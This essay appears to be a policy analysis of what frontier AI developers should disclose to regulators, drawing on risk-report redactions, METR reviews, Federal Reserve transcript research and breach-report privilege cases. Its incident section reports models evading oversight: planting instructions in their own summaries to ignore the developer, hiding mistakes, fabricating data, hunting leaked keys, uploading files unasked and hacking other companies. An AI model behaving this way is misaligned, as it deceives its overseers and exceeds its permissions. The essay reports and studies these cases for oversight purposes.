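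A reported failure rate of zero can mean several things. If a developer trains a model on situations that resemble the test, the model may have learned to behave well only in those situations. The number of runs also matters. When a model never fails in *n* independent runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the 95% confidence level. A hundred clean runs are therefore compatible with a failure rate of 3%, and ten thousand with 0.03%. To interpret the result, a regulator would need the number of runs and a description of how the test relates to the model's training. A developer could easily supply the number of runs but might resist giving the description, on the grounds that it is a trade secret.

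### A blank answer in a staff survey

OpenAI's rule for ambiguous results makes a model look more dangerous. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic resolved an ambiguous result the other way, apparently by mistake. Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research, based partly on a survey of its own staff about their use of the model. METR's review (2026) found that one person had left a question blank and Anthropic had summarised the results as if that person had given a negative answer.

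METR had broader complaints about the survey, including its small sample, its wording and its overly coarse answer options. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR wrote that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on Anthropic's evidence alone, but accepted it because of evidence that arrived after the model's release, including results from METR's own tests.

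A reader who saw only the conclusion would have been right about Opus 4.6 but would have misjudged how well Anthropic could support that conclusion. The misjudgment is more dangerous because the company might use the same sort of survey on a stronger model.

Employees' survey answers are also hard to classify under a rule that separates facts from opinions. Each answer is one person's opinion of a model, recorded internally before the company reaches a conclusion about risk, but Anthropic used the answers as measurements. If a developer relies on a survey, it should have to give the regulator the questions and the individual answers, with names removed. Otherwise it could keep the survey private as deliberation while publishing a favourable summary, and nobody outside the company could tell what the summary left out.

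### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research is a doubling of the usual pace. In the public version of its August risk report, the company wrote that AI had sped up its work considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2" (quoted in Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026). Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) relayed this to investors, reporting that the company didn't yet believe its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI.

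Anthropic gave METR a private version, which Brinsa described as less definite. The company's central estimate was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator, a measure that should move before the overall pace does, implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR thought Anthropic would have informed readers better by describing the result as about two.

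The figures behind the indicator are facts, and the 1.97 is calculated from them. Choosing that indicator, combining it with other evidence and deciding how far to trust the result were all judgments. The published phrase was also a judgment, although it reads like a measurement. It compares an estimate with a threshold, and the 1.5% gap between 1.97 and 2 is smaller than anyone can measure in the acceleration of research.

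Anthropic's sentence was defensible, because the company's best guess was under two and it had some reason to think the true figure was even lower. But the sentence left out that Anthropic was close to its own threshold and might already have passed it. Because the threshold is meant to give early warning, that was probably the most useful thing Anthropic knew.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. A developer that published only the risk conclusion would have hidden the disagreement over the threshold.

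A facts-only rule would have fixed part of the problem. Anthropic would have had to disclose the indicator's figures, and others could have calculated 1.97 in August instead of waiting for METR's review. But the admission that exceeding two was plausible is an opinion, so Anthropic could have kept it private. The rule from *Omnicare* would work better here, because a developer that announced it was below a threshold while privately considering the opposite plausible would have to disclose that view or drop the announcement.

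### What METR could see and what it could publish

The review came out alongside a much larger study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the study at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. They held around fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

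METR's access was limited. It neither requested nor received a chance to try Anthropic's unreleased models, Brinsa notes, and Anthropic could decline individual requests. Midway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had not yet reached a conclusion on that question, Bot Mutiny reports.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence METR could publish was a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale. METR compared how quickly Anthropic's scores rose before and after October 2025.

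| Basis | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of the index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Alternative choices in the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 wouldn't surprise it |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. The range also widens when METR changes its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, and Brinsa reports METR's view that most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well. The figure therefore depends on judgment despite its apparent precision, and METR showed how much by publishing the alternatives.

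METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that including the newest unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Outsiders who tracked only released models would have seen weaker evidence of a lasting change.

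METR also guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the company's best internal model made them about twelve times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. A researcher who writes code twelve times faster may still have to wait for a training run to finish.

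Comparing METR's estimate with Anthropic's threshold takes another judgment, because the two use different baselines. METR compared the new pace with the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the threshold uses the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much to the research. If Anthropic's progress was unusually slow just before late 2025, METR's method could exaggerate the speed-up. Cotra nevertheless read METR's assessment as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and didn't see the redacted evidence. A few days before Cotra's paper, Anthropic had written in its share-sale filing only that it might soon cross the threshold.

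Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information. METR writes that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR added a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, the evidence METR had seen but couldn't describe included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (gains from better methods, not more computing power), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Cotra notes that Anthropic also redacted METR's reasons for thinking that AI was responsible for most of the continuing speed-up, so readers saw the 80% guess but not the reasoning behind it.

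The public received METR's opinions while most of the supporting measurements stayed private, which is nearly the reverse of what a facts-only rule would produce. It isn't a complete reversal because forecasts and estimates of algorithmic progress also involve a lot of judgment. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were unsure how to put it together. Publishing that evidence wouldn't have settled the question, but it would have let other experts try to answer it.

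According to METR, Anthropic did not want confidential information to speed up its competitors. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder responsible for the company's safety framework, conceded that the redactions would make METR's conclusions harder for outsiders to check, but defended them, saying the details had commercial value and could help rival labs. There is also a safety argument for the redactions. If AI that speeds up AI research is dangerous, instructions for achieving it shouldn't be public.

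Anthropic wasn't withholding these measurements to protect candid staff discussions, so a promise to protect those discussions would have given it no reason to release them. Neither argument for withholding the measurements justifies keeping them from a regulator that doesn't build models and can store them securely. Mowshowitz accepts the redactions as necessary to get any report at all, but suggests that Congress subpoena the full version.

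### Checks on what a company removes

Someone reading a redacted report can't judge whether the missing parts matter. METR addresses this with redaction statements, short notices explaining what rights a developer had over the text and whether it used them. For the November assessment, METR negotiated the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material.

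Three of these statements from 2026 show how differently readers should treat reports that look alike. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (METR, 2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that nothing redacted was important to its conclusions except where noted. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say that Anthropic removed nothing from their review, which covers another part of the August risk report. The third is the earlier statement that most of the key evidence was gone.

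A statement like this partly serves the purpose of a Vaughn index. METR's table comes closer because it names categories of missing evidence. By contrast, one entry in the contents list of Anthropic's February risk report reads only "[Appendix redacted]", so readers know that an appendix is missing but not what it is about. Even METR found some of the November redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

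The terms governing a statement's publication matter as much as its wording. Anthropic could have vetoed the review by Jurkovic and colleagues. They report that Anthropic redacted nothing and that its feedback led only to minor wording changes, clarifications and improvements in method. But if a developer can veto reviews, the public may see only the ones it allows. METR was already working on that review when Anthropic announced new arrangements for independent evaluators, and METR expects different terms in future. Bot Mutiny adds that METR acknowledged a pressure that no contract removes, since METR could lose access later if it criticised a company's redactions.

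Reviewers can also check redactions directly if they see the full text. Anthropic tried this in a 2025 pilot report on the risk that its models would sabotage its work. According to Anthropic (2025), it redacted passages that would directly increase the risk of misuse, or that would reveal commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit to justify it. The second criterion requires Anthropic to weigh its own interests against the public's. It therefore gave all the redacted text to METR and to its internal Stress-Testing Team, and asked both whether the redactions were appropriate. METR (2025) found them justified on balance and accurately marked.

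METR has also read some internal criticism. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), it received an unredacted draft of the Stress-Testing Team's review. In 2026 Anthropic shared a similar draft, apparently in connection with a report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and METR (2026) also received five passages missing from that report's public version. METR used some of the non-public information from that earlier work when it assessed the February risk report. A strict facts-only rule would protect these drafts from disclosure, since they contain staff opinions written before a final version. Anthropic showed them to METR anyway, although a formal review is presumably more guarded than the messages staff exchange while writing it.

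Anthropic gave a copy of its model Mythos 5 access to internal Slack channels, documents and code, and asked whether the draft of its August report misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted what the company knew. The Next Web reports that the model took 24 minutes and began by disclosing its own conflict of interest. No human auditor could search that much material so quickly, and a regulator might one day use such a tool to look for undisclosed disagreements without reading every message. But Anthropic trained the model, chose what it could read and published the result. A regulator would at least want to choose the model and the questions, and to confirm that nobody had left out relevant channels.

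### Reporting what went wrong

Developers have also begun to report incidents voluntarily. On September 16, 2026, OpenAI published six reports of unexpected or concerning model behaviour and a procedure for future cases in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Kai Chen, a research lead on OpenAI's alignment team, said the company was acting voluntarily because the industry had no common framework with explicit disclosure standards (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*).

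An unreleased model related to Astra wrote instructions into its own summaries of earlier work, including directions to ignore messages from the developer. OpenAI identified 27 affected summaries. During the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, models hid mistakes and invented missing historical data. In another case, a model searched public code for leaked access keys and fabricated earnings data when it couldn't find the real figures. Models also uploaded files to public hosting services without asking the user, exchanged answers between supposedly separate training runs through Artifactory, and shared a workbook online despite instructions to use only local files.

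Hardly any of these events would clearly count as a critical safety incident under California's SB 53, because they apparently hurt nobody and didn't clearly raise the risk of a catastrophe. OpenAI's voluntary standard is broader, and the company says it favours transparency even when it is unsure how significant an incident is.

The descriptions mix observation with interpretation. Records can show whether a file reached a public server. But to describe a model as aiming to conceal its mistakes, someone has to infer a purpose from its outputs or reasoning, and a reader would need the transcript to check that inference. The count of 27 summaries also depends on what OpenAI counted as affected.

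OpenAI says it observed the behaviour in the last six months, but Fried and Sabin date the earliest incident to October, about eleven months before the announcement. They could both be right if OpenAI noticed some of the incidents long after they happened. Required incident reports should therefore give separate dates for the event and its discovery. The interval would also give a regulator some idea of how well the company's monitoring works.

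Under the new procedure, any OpenAI employee can flag a suspected case. The safety and alignment teams review it and assign it to one of three tracks, as Fried and Sabin describe:

| Track | Time to publication |
|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | 6 business days |
| Minor investigation | 12 business days |
| Larger investigation, generally for complex cases involving other companies | Longer |

OpenAI may issue an early notice before it finishes investigating, and security, legal or responsible-disclosure obligations can delay the details. The deadlines are short, but OpenAI itself decides which track a case goes on. The most serious incidents are likely to be complex and involve another company, as the Hugging Face attack did, so they would usually go on the slowest track.

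If employees think OpenAI should disclose an incident and are overruled, they can take the matter to senior leadership, but this doesn't tell outsiders about the disagreement. OpenAI could publish how many cases employees flagged, how many it disclosed and how many went to senior leadership, without revealing what anyone said. If a regulator saw that employees had flagged hundreds of cases and OpenAI had disclosed six, it would know to ask about the rest.

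Anthropic's disclosures about its own incidents show how much a company can leave out when it chooses which facts to report. In a letter dated August 10, 2026 (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026), members of Congress asked about three incidents in which Anthropic's models had hacked other companies without Anthropic's knowledge. They complained that the company had disclosed some information but not the relevant logs.

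In a follow-up letter, Rep. Casar's office noted that Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 test runs but hadn't fully explained which models, period and kinds of test they covered, or whether it could now affirm that there were no other incidents. Three incidents in 141,006 runs is about one in 47,000, but if models had no way to reach the internet in most of those runs, the rate among the rest could be far higher.

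The members also wanted the task prompts, what the models' reasoning traces showed, and an account of how one model had tried to obtain funds and how close it came to succeeding. A facts-only rule would cover all of these. The members also asked whether anyone inside or outside Anthropic had warned the company that such an incident might happen. Anthropic could answer by giving the date of each warning, who received it and what the company did next, while keeping the discussion that followed private.

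## Does the prospect of disclosure make internal discussion less candid?

Courts have protected internal debate for decades with very little evidence that disclosure harms it, and even FOIA's foreseeable-harm test doesn't demand any.

The candour argument rests on two claims. The first is that people hold back when they expect outsiders to read their discussion. The second is that this loss of frankness harms decisions more than being read by outsiders improves them. Even if the first claim is true, the second could be false if, for instance, people who expect outside readers also check their facts more carefully.

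Both claims are hard to test because researchers can't usually read conversations that the participants believed were private. An accident at the US Federal Reserve let researchers read some.

### The Federal Reserve's tapes

The Federal Reserve's Federal Open Market Committee sets US interest rates. Staff had taped its meetings since the 1970s to help them write minutes, and members believed the tapes were then erased. In October 1993, under pressure from politicians, Chairman Alan Greenspan revealed that the Fed had kept transcripts all along. The Fed soon agreed to publish the old transcripts, and later decided to publish new ones with a five-year delay. Greenspan had warned Congress that publication would leave only "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

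Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, compared meetings before and after the discovery, using data from 72 meetings between 1989 and 1997. At each one, Greenspan proposed an interest rate, the other officials gave their views, and the committee voted. After 1993, officials were less likely to disagree with the proposal aloud, even after Meade and Stasavage allowed for the state of the economy and the Fed's inflation forecasts. The discovery didn't affect the votes, which is a useful check because the Fed had published them all along.

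Spoken disagreement was fairly rare over the whole period. In corrected figures, Meade (2005), in *The FOMC*, counted it in 11.8% of voters' statements about the interest rate and 19.3% of non-voters'. This amounts to roughly 180 objections in 1,205 statements, so any estimate of the fall in disagreement depends on a modest number of cases. Only 7.5% of official votes were dissents, so officials often objected in discussion and then voted with Greenspan. Meade cites a similar pattern at the US Supreme Court in the late 1800s, when justices disagreed in 40% of private votes but only 9% of official decisions. Some of them may have changed their minds, but both gaps suggest that people disagree less when the public can see it.

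Fewer objections don't necessarily make a discussion worse. Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, used software to sort the words in the transcripts by topic. They looked separately at the committee's review of the economy, for which members prepare, and its more spontaneous debate about interest rates. In the review, members used 53% more numbers after 1993 than before. In the debate, they spoke at greater length but made fewer separate statements and asked fewer questions, as if they were reading from a script.

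The economy also changed around 1993, and the Fed began to edit the transcripts lightly, which may have removed some interruptions. Hansen and colleagues therefore compared newer members with experienced ones, reasoning that newcomers have more of a reputation to build. Newcomers used more figures and covered more topics in the economic review. In the debate about rates, they interrupted less, kept to fewer topics and used less language associated with dissent. Publicity seems to have made newcomers both better prepared and more conformist.

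Hansen and colleagues weighed these effects by measuring how much other members took up the topics a speaker raised. Newcomers became more influential, especially with Greenspan, which suggests that their extra preparation mattered at least as much as their lost dissent. This evidence is indirect, since people can follow a well-prepared speaker who is wrong.

Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello (2026), in *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making*, tried to estimate how publication affected the quality of advice. They fitted a model of how members form and report their views to meetings from 1970 to 2008. In their estimates, publication reduced dissent on average but made correct recommendations more likely overall, improving advice in recessions and worsening it in booms. In the model, advice improved mainly because members who habitually leaned towards higher or lower rates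 hid their leanings to look competent and unbiased. These results depend heavily on the model, because nobody can observe directly which interest rate was right.

The Fed studies support the claim that people object less when they expect their words to be made public, even five years later. They provide much weaker evidence that decisions get worse. An AI developer has more reason than the Fed to worry about lost objections, because a safety decision may depend on the one engineer who noticed something odd in a model transcript. A committee that averages nineteen views of the economy can lose a few without much harm.

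### Meetings before the meeting

Disclosure can also move debate into unrecorded meetings. *Transparency and Pre-meetings* (Swank, Swank and Visser, 2006) models a three-person committee whose members want to look competent. Competent people tend to agree, so members prefer to hide their disagreements. If the committee has to publish a transcript, they meet informally beforehand, settle the matter, and then show no disagreement in the official meeting. When everyone attends the informal meeting, the public learns no more than it would under secrecy. When some members miss it, the decision rests on less information and is usually worse than if the committee had met in secret.

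Secrecy can also lead to worse decisions in this model. Members start out sceptical of change, so when they choose it, outsiders infer that all of them found good evidence for it. Members who care enough about their reputations may therefore choose change on weak evidence.

The Fed's voting record is consistent with members conferring before meetings. Between 1957 and 1993, the Fed's governors, who work together in Washington, cast more than half of all dissenting votes. From 1994 to 2013 they cast 4 out of 76, and the presidents of the regional Fed banks cast the rest. Calomiris (2020) attributes the decline to governors negotiating embarrassing disagreements outside the meeting. But the publication of transcripts may not be the cause, because votes were public throughout and Meade and Stasavage found that publication had no effect on them up to 1997.

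If a regulator could routinely read every safety memo at OpenAI, engineers could discuss a decision in person and write the memo afterwards. The memos would then omit the arguments, so neither the regulator nor OpenAI's own staff could later use them to find out why the company had made the decision.

### Seeing the advice and seeing the result

A 2005 model by Andrea Prat, who also worked on the 2018 Fed study, helps explain why some disclosures are riskier than others. In the model, an expert acts on someone else's behalf. As Swank and colleagues summarise the result, the person relying on the expert always benefits from seeing the consequences of the expert's action, but may lose by seeing the action itself. An expert whose action is visible may ignore private information and do what people expect a competent expert to do.

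An invented example from AI testing shows how this can happen. Half of models have a hidden flaw. Half of reviewers are able and half are weak, and they don't know which they are. Both kinds notice 80% of real flaws, but weak reviewers also see signs of a flaw in 40% of sound models, while able reviewers see them in none. A reviewer who sees signs of a flaw has an 80% chance of being right, so the company would want to know. The table shows the average probability that outsiders who expect honest advice will later assign to this reviewer being able.

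| What outsiders learn | Reviewer speaks up | Reviewer stays quiet |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the advice was right | 50% | 31% |
| Whether it was right, and what it was | 40% | 53% |

A reviewer who wants to look competent will speak up about a possible flaw if outsiders learn only whether the advice was right, but does better by staying quiet if they also learn what the advice was. Outsiders who know the advice can tell a false alarm from a missed flaw. False alarms hurt a reviewer's reputation more, because only weak reviewers raise them, while weak and strong reviewers miss real flaws equally often.

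This favours giving outsiders test results and incident records before giving them staff advice. But the result depends on what people take as a sign of a weak reviewer. If weak reviewers were known for missing flaws, publishing advice would encourage reviewers to raise doubts they didn't have. Outsiders also need to see the outcome, and if the company responds to a warning by shelving the model, they may never find out whether the warning was right.

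### Lawyers and breach reports

Attorney-client privilege already lets companies keep candid discussion private when they are seeking legal advice. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the tax authority wanted the answers that a drug company's employees had given its lawyers about payments to foreign officials. The Supreme Court let the company withhold them, reasoning that lawyers need frank information to give sound advice. The government could still ask the employees what they had done, but not what they had told the lawyers.

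Cyberattacks make this hard to apply, because a company needs a report on a breach both to defend itself in court and to repair its systems. In 2019 Capital One, a bank, discovered that somebody had stolen data on 100 million of its customers. The next day it hired the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton, which directed the security company Mandiant to investigate. Mandiant wrote a report that gave a timeline, analysed which defences had failed, and recommended repairs. Customers sued and requested the report.

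In 2020, a federal court ordered Capital One to hand over Mandiant's report on the bank's data breach. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023), in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, explain that Capital One hadn't shown that the report would have been substantially different if a lawsuit had been unlikely. The bank had Mandiant on retainer before the breach, and it shared the report with technical and management staff.

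The law firm Clark Hill lost a similar dispute in January 2021. Hackers had broken into its systems, and personal information about its client Guo Wengui had appeared online. Clark Hill said it had run two investigations, an ordinary one by its usual security company and a confidential one for its lawyers. The retailer Target had succeeded with that approach in 2015. But another law firm, WSGR, notes that Clark Hill's ordinary investigation had produced no comparable report. Clark Hill had also shared the supposedly confidential report with its managers, its IT staff and the FBI, and the report contained pages of security recommendations. The court concluded that Clark Hill had wanted security expertise rather than legal advice.

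Both companies lost partly because people outside the legal team had found the reports useful. A cautious lawyer could respond by keeping the next report from those people, or by not having one written. *What's Good for Litigation Isn't Necessarily Good for Cybersecurity* (Milch, 2021), by a former general counsel of Verizon, quotes Debevoise's advice after the Clark Hill ruling to consider, among other things, whether to have any report at all.

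Many lawyers apparently discourage investigators from writing reports after a breach. Schwarcz and colleagues conducted 69 interviews between 2020 and 2022 with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers, regulators and others who deal with breaches. None of the 23 lawyers always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half normally told them not to. One lawyer estimated that 75% of their cases had written reports before the Capital One ruling and at most 25% did afterwards.

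Several lawyers particularly disliked written recommendations. One worried that a client might carry out only three of nine recommendations and then suffer a second attack that one of the other six would have stopped. Lawyers also controlled who could talk to the investigators. Some insisted on being copied on every email, and the employees who knew the systems best often had to leave a call once they had answered the questions. Insurers almost never received anything in writing, and lawyers routinely refused to give written documents to regulators and the police.

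When lawyers did allow a report, they repeatedly asked for one that contained only facts, but they disagreed with investigators about what counted as a fact. A former investigator recalled arguing for two or three days with lawyers who didn't want a report to say that a particular server was vulnerable. The investigator considered this a fact, while a lawyer may have seen it as an opinion that would help the other side. A facts-only rule for AI would produce the same argument over whether a sandbox was "insecure".

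The interviews can't show how common these practices are or prove what causes them, as Schwarcz and colleagues acknowledge. Investigators also have a commercial interest in writing reports and selling further work. Many lawyers thought spoken advice was enough, but some of them shared the investigators' worry that a company without a written report would find it harder to learn from an attack. Staff leave or forget what they were told, and IT teams have no report to show managers when they ask for money. Lawyers were also more willing to have a report written when the company's security had been good, so the worst failures tend to be the least documented.

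### Fear of exposure and fear of liability

A foolish remark about inflation could embarrass a Fed governor but would not lead to a lawsuit, and governors could avoid the embarrassment by saying less. The breach lawyers were worried about creating evidence for lawsuits, so they changed what investigators examined and wrote down, and who received it.

A promise to keep deliberation private reduces the risk of embarrassment, but it does little to protect a company from damaging evidence. The most damaging evidence is often a fact, such as the date on which staff learned that a sandbox had a flaw. A facts-only rule would require the company to disclose that date, so by itself the rule could give a worried company another reason not to look for the flaw.

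Protecting internal deliberation from disclosure might make companies less afraid of written recommendations, which are both opinions and evidence that the company knew about a problem. But the protection would have this effect only if it also applied in private lawsuits, because an injured customer could otherwise use an engineer's memo against the company even if a regulator couldn't read it.

Some evidence suggests that fear of liability affects records more than it affects testing. Companies can rarely claim privilege for security checks done before a breach, but most of the people Schwarcz and colleagues interviewed thought the risk of disclosure did little to deter such checks, because preventing an attack is worth much more than avoiding an awkward document. The lawyers did tone the documents down. One told the security company to leave a very alarming assessment as a draft. AI developers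 will probably keep running tests that help them build and sell models. They have less to gain from tests that can only produce bad news, so a law would most need to require those.

To address both fears, Schwarcz and colleagues propose making breach investigations confidential, whether or not a lawyer ran them, and requiring companies to disclose specified forensic evidence and analysis. Their proposal goes further than a facts-only rule because companies would have to disclose some analysis. Milch proposes a similar protection for investigations, modelled on the patient-safety statute that covers hospitals, but litigants could still obtain the logs and other evidence that investigators examined.

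### No general privilege for self-criticism

Companies have also asked courts for a broader protection, usually called the self-critical analysis privilege, that would cover any frank review of their own conduct. Courts have mostly refused, because they generally want all the relevant evidence and hesitate to create a new privilege based on a prediction about how people will behave.

The Supreme Court rejected a similar claim in *University of Pennsylvania v. EEOC* (1990). After the university refused a professor tenure, she complained of discrimination, and the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission subpoenaed confidential reviews by her colleagues. The university argued that reviewers would stop being frank. The Court answered that Congress had applied discrimination law to universities without protecting these files, which might contain the best evidence of why the university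 had turned her down. It also doubted the university's prediction, writing that some reviewers might become less candid but others might support their judgments with specific examples. The Fed's officials similarly began to use more figures a few years later.

*Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises* (1992) involved facts closer to an AI developer's situation. An injured seaman wanted the minutes of his ship's safety committee, and the cruise company claimed the self-critical analysis privilege. The Ninth Circuit held that routine safety reviews before an accident don't qualify, even if the privilege exists in other settings. It reasoned that companies have plenty of reasons to carry out these reviews without the privilege, including avoiding accidents and the lawsuits that follow. Minutes of an AI developer's regular safety meetings resemble those of a ship's safety committee, so the developer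 would probably have to produce them in a federal lawsuit in California.

The court's reasoning is more convincing about whether a company holds safety meetings than about what people say in them, since a company can hold every scheduled meeting and still keep bland minutes.

### Staff and outside reviewers at AI companies

Arguments about frontier developers have so far had to rely mainly on evidence from other industries. In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) expect some employees to withhold or alter information when an outsider checks whether a developer follows its own safety framework. Staff may fear retaliation from managers or colleagues, worry about breaking confidentiality agreements, doubt that speaking up will change anything, or want to protect a product release that will benefit them financially. Fear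 of liability matters too, because a review showing that the company knew of a potential harm and didn't respond properly could help someone prove negligence.

The same paper cites contrary research, which found that employees tend to perform better when they expect an audit and sometimes tell auditors about problems that they haven't told senior management. An engineer whose manager has already dismissed a warning may find an outsider easier to talk to, although the candour argument usually assumes that people speak most freely inside the company.

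Homewood and colleagues suggest anonymous surveys, private interviews and strong protection for whistleblowers. These measures could make engineers less afraid to speak, because they hide who made a criticism while still letting reviewers and regulators hear it. They would work less well in a small team, where everyone can guess who wrote what. They also do nothing about the company's own fear of liability, since an anonymous warning can still prove that the company was warned.

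Some AI companies already handle incidents through lawyers. According to Schwarcz and colleagues, CrowdStrike reported that outside lawyers directed 49% of its investigations in 2020. OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face attack involved CrowdStrike, and OpenAI still published a technical report, so involving lawyers doesn't always prevent a company from writing one.

Insurers could give developers a financial reason to keep better records. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) recommends that insurers encourage or require structured forensic reports before settling major claims involving AI agents. Cyber insurers have mostly been reluctant to demand such reports. They could lose customers by insisting, and a frank report could cost them money because they often pay for the lawsuits that follow a breach. AI insurers that cover developers' legal costs would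 have the same reason not to ask for frank reports.

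## The case for disclosing facts only, tested premise by premise

Evidence about candour bears on only one step of the argument for a facts-only rule. The full argument has five premises:

1. Regulators can separate facts from deliberation without distorting either.
2. Exposing deliberation makes safety decisions worse.
3. Facts are enough for oversight.
4. Somebody outside the company can check what it withholds.
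5. A private company's deliberations deserve the same protection as a government's.

If all five premises are true, a legislature should require developers to disclose test results and incident facts and let them keep the rest private. If one premise is doubtful, the legislature can sometimes fix the rule by adding to it, for instance by requiring developers to make a record they otherwise wouldn't.

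### An invented memo

The simplest way to find out whether facts separate cleanly from deliberation is to try it on a document. The memo described here is invented. A developer has given a new model 60 hacking tasks, and its safety framework (also invented) calls for extra safeguards if a model solves 75% of them. The memo contains eight items:

- The model solved 41 tasks, failed 13 and refused 6.
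- If refusals count as successes, the score is 47.
- The engineers who ran the test expect a higher score if they get two more weeks.
- A reviewer concludes that the model has crossed the threshold.
- A manager recommends delaying the release.
- The company's lawyer advises on its legal duties.
- During the test, an agent reached an outside network for 40 minutes.
- The final decision, added at the end, is that the model hasn't crossed the threshold, because a refused task isn't a solved one.

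The table applies four bodies of law to each item, each under its own assumptions. Exemption 5 covers only government records, so that column treats the developer as an agency. The patient-safety column assumes that Congress has extended the hospital privilege to AI developers and that staff wrote the memo inside a protected review system. The *Omnicare* column assumes the developer has told investors it believes the model is below the threshold. The column for California's SB 53 assumes it is a large developer about to release the model.

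| Item | Exemption 5 | Patient-safety model | *Omnicare* | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 of 60 solved | Disclose | Withhold the memo; the test log stays available | Disclose if leaving it out would mislead | Publish a summary of results |
| 47 with refusals | Probably disclose the count, but not the argument for it | Withhold, though anyone with the log can recount | Probably disclose | No express duty |
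| Engineers' forecast | Withhold | Withhold | Disclose its substance if it undercuts the stated opinion | No express duty |
| Reviewer's dissent | Withhold | Withhold | Depends on the reviewer's role | No express duty |
| Manager's recommendation | Withhold | Withhold | Probably withhold | No express duty |
| Lawyer's advice | Withhold | Withhold | Withhold, unless it contradicts the stated opinion | No express duty |
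| 40 minutes on an outside network | Disclose | Withhold the memo; the network log stays available | Disclose if the company claims its tests were contained | Probably no report |
| Final decision and reasons | Disclose | Withhold, unless another record exists | Optional, but must not mislead | Publish a summary of the result |

The score and the network contact are easy to classify as facts, and the manager's recommendation and the lawyer's advice as material that every column usually protects.

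Even an obvious fact can stay hidden, though, if the law doesn't require anyone to disclose it. California law probably wouldn't require a report of the 40 minutes, because nobody was hurt and the agent may not have deceived anyone. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted that changes to the bill had narrowed some categories of incident to those that actually cause harm. A legislature could reverse that change without requiring developers to disclose their internal deliberations.

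### The six refusals

The company can get three different scores from the same transcripts. Counting refusals as failures gives 41 of 60 tasks solved, or 68%. Leaving them out gives 41 of 54, or 76%, and counting them as successes gives 47 of 60, or 78%. Only the 68% is below the threshold, so the result depends on how the company counts refusals.

An agency would probably have to release both figures, 41 and 47, since each follows mechanically from the transcripts, but it could withhold its staff's argument about which to use. Under *Omnicare*, investors have a better chance of learning why the choice matters. A company that announced its model was below the threshold, without mentioning that a more cautious scoring rule put it above, would probably mislead investors about the basis for its opinion.

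Separate counts of solved, failed and refused tasks would fix most of this, though they wouldn't show whether the company chose its scoring rule after seeing the results. But the date it chose the rule is also a fact, and the company could disclose it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) suggests that evaluators specify their measures and success criteria before they know the results, as scientists do when they preregister a study. A regulator with a dated record of those choices would have much less need to read the internal argument.

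### Two more weeks

The engineers' forecast is a harder case. It is an opinion written before the decision, so an agency could withhold it, but it also suggests that the company stopped testing too early. The model would reach 45, which is exactly 75%, by solving only four more tasks.

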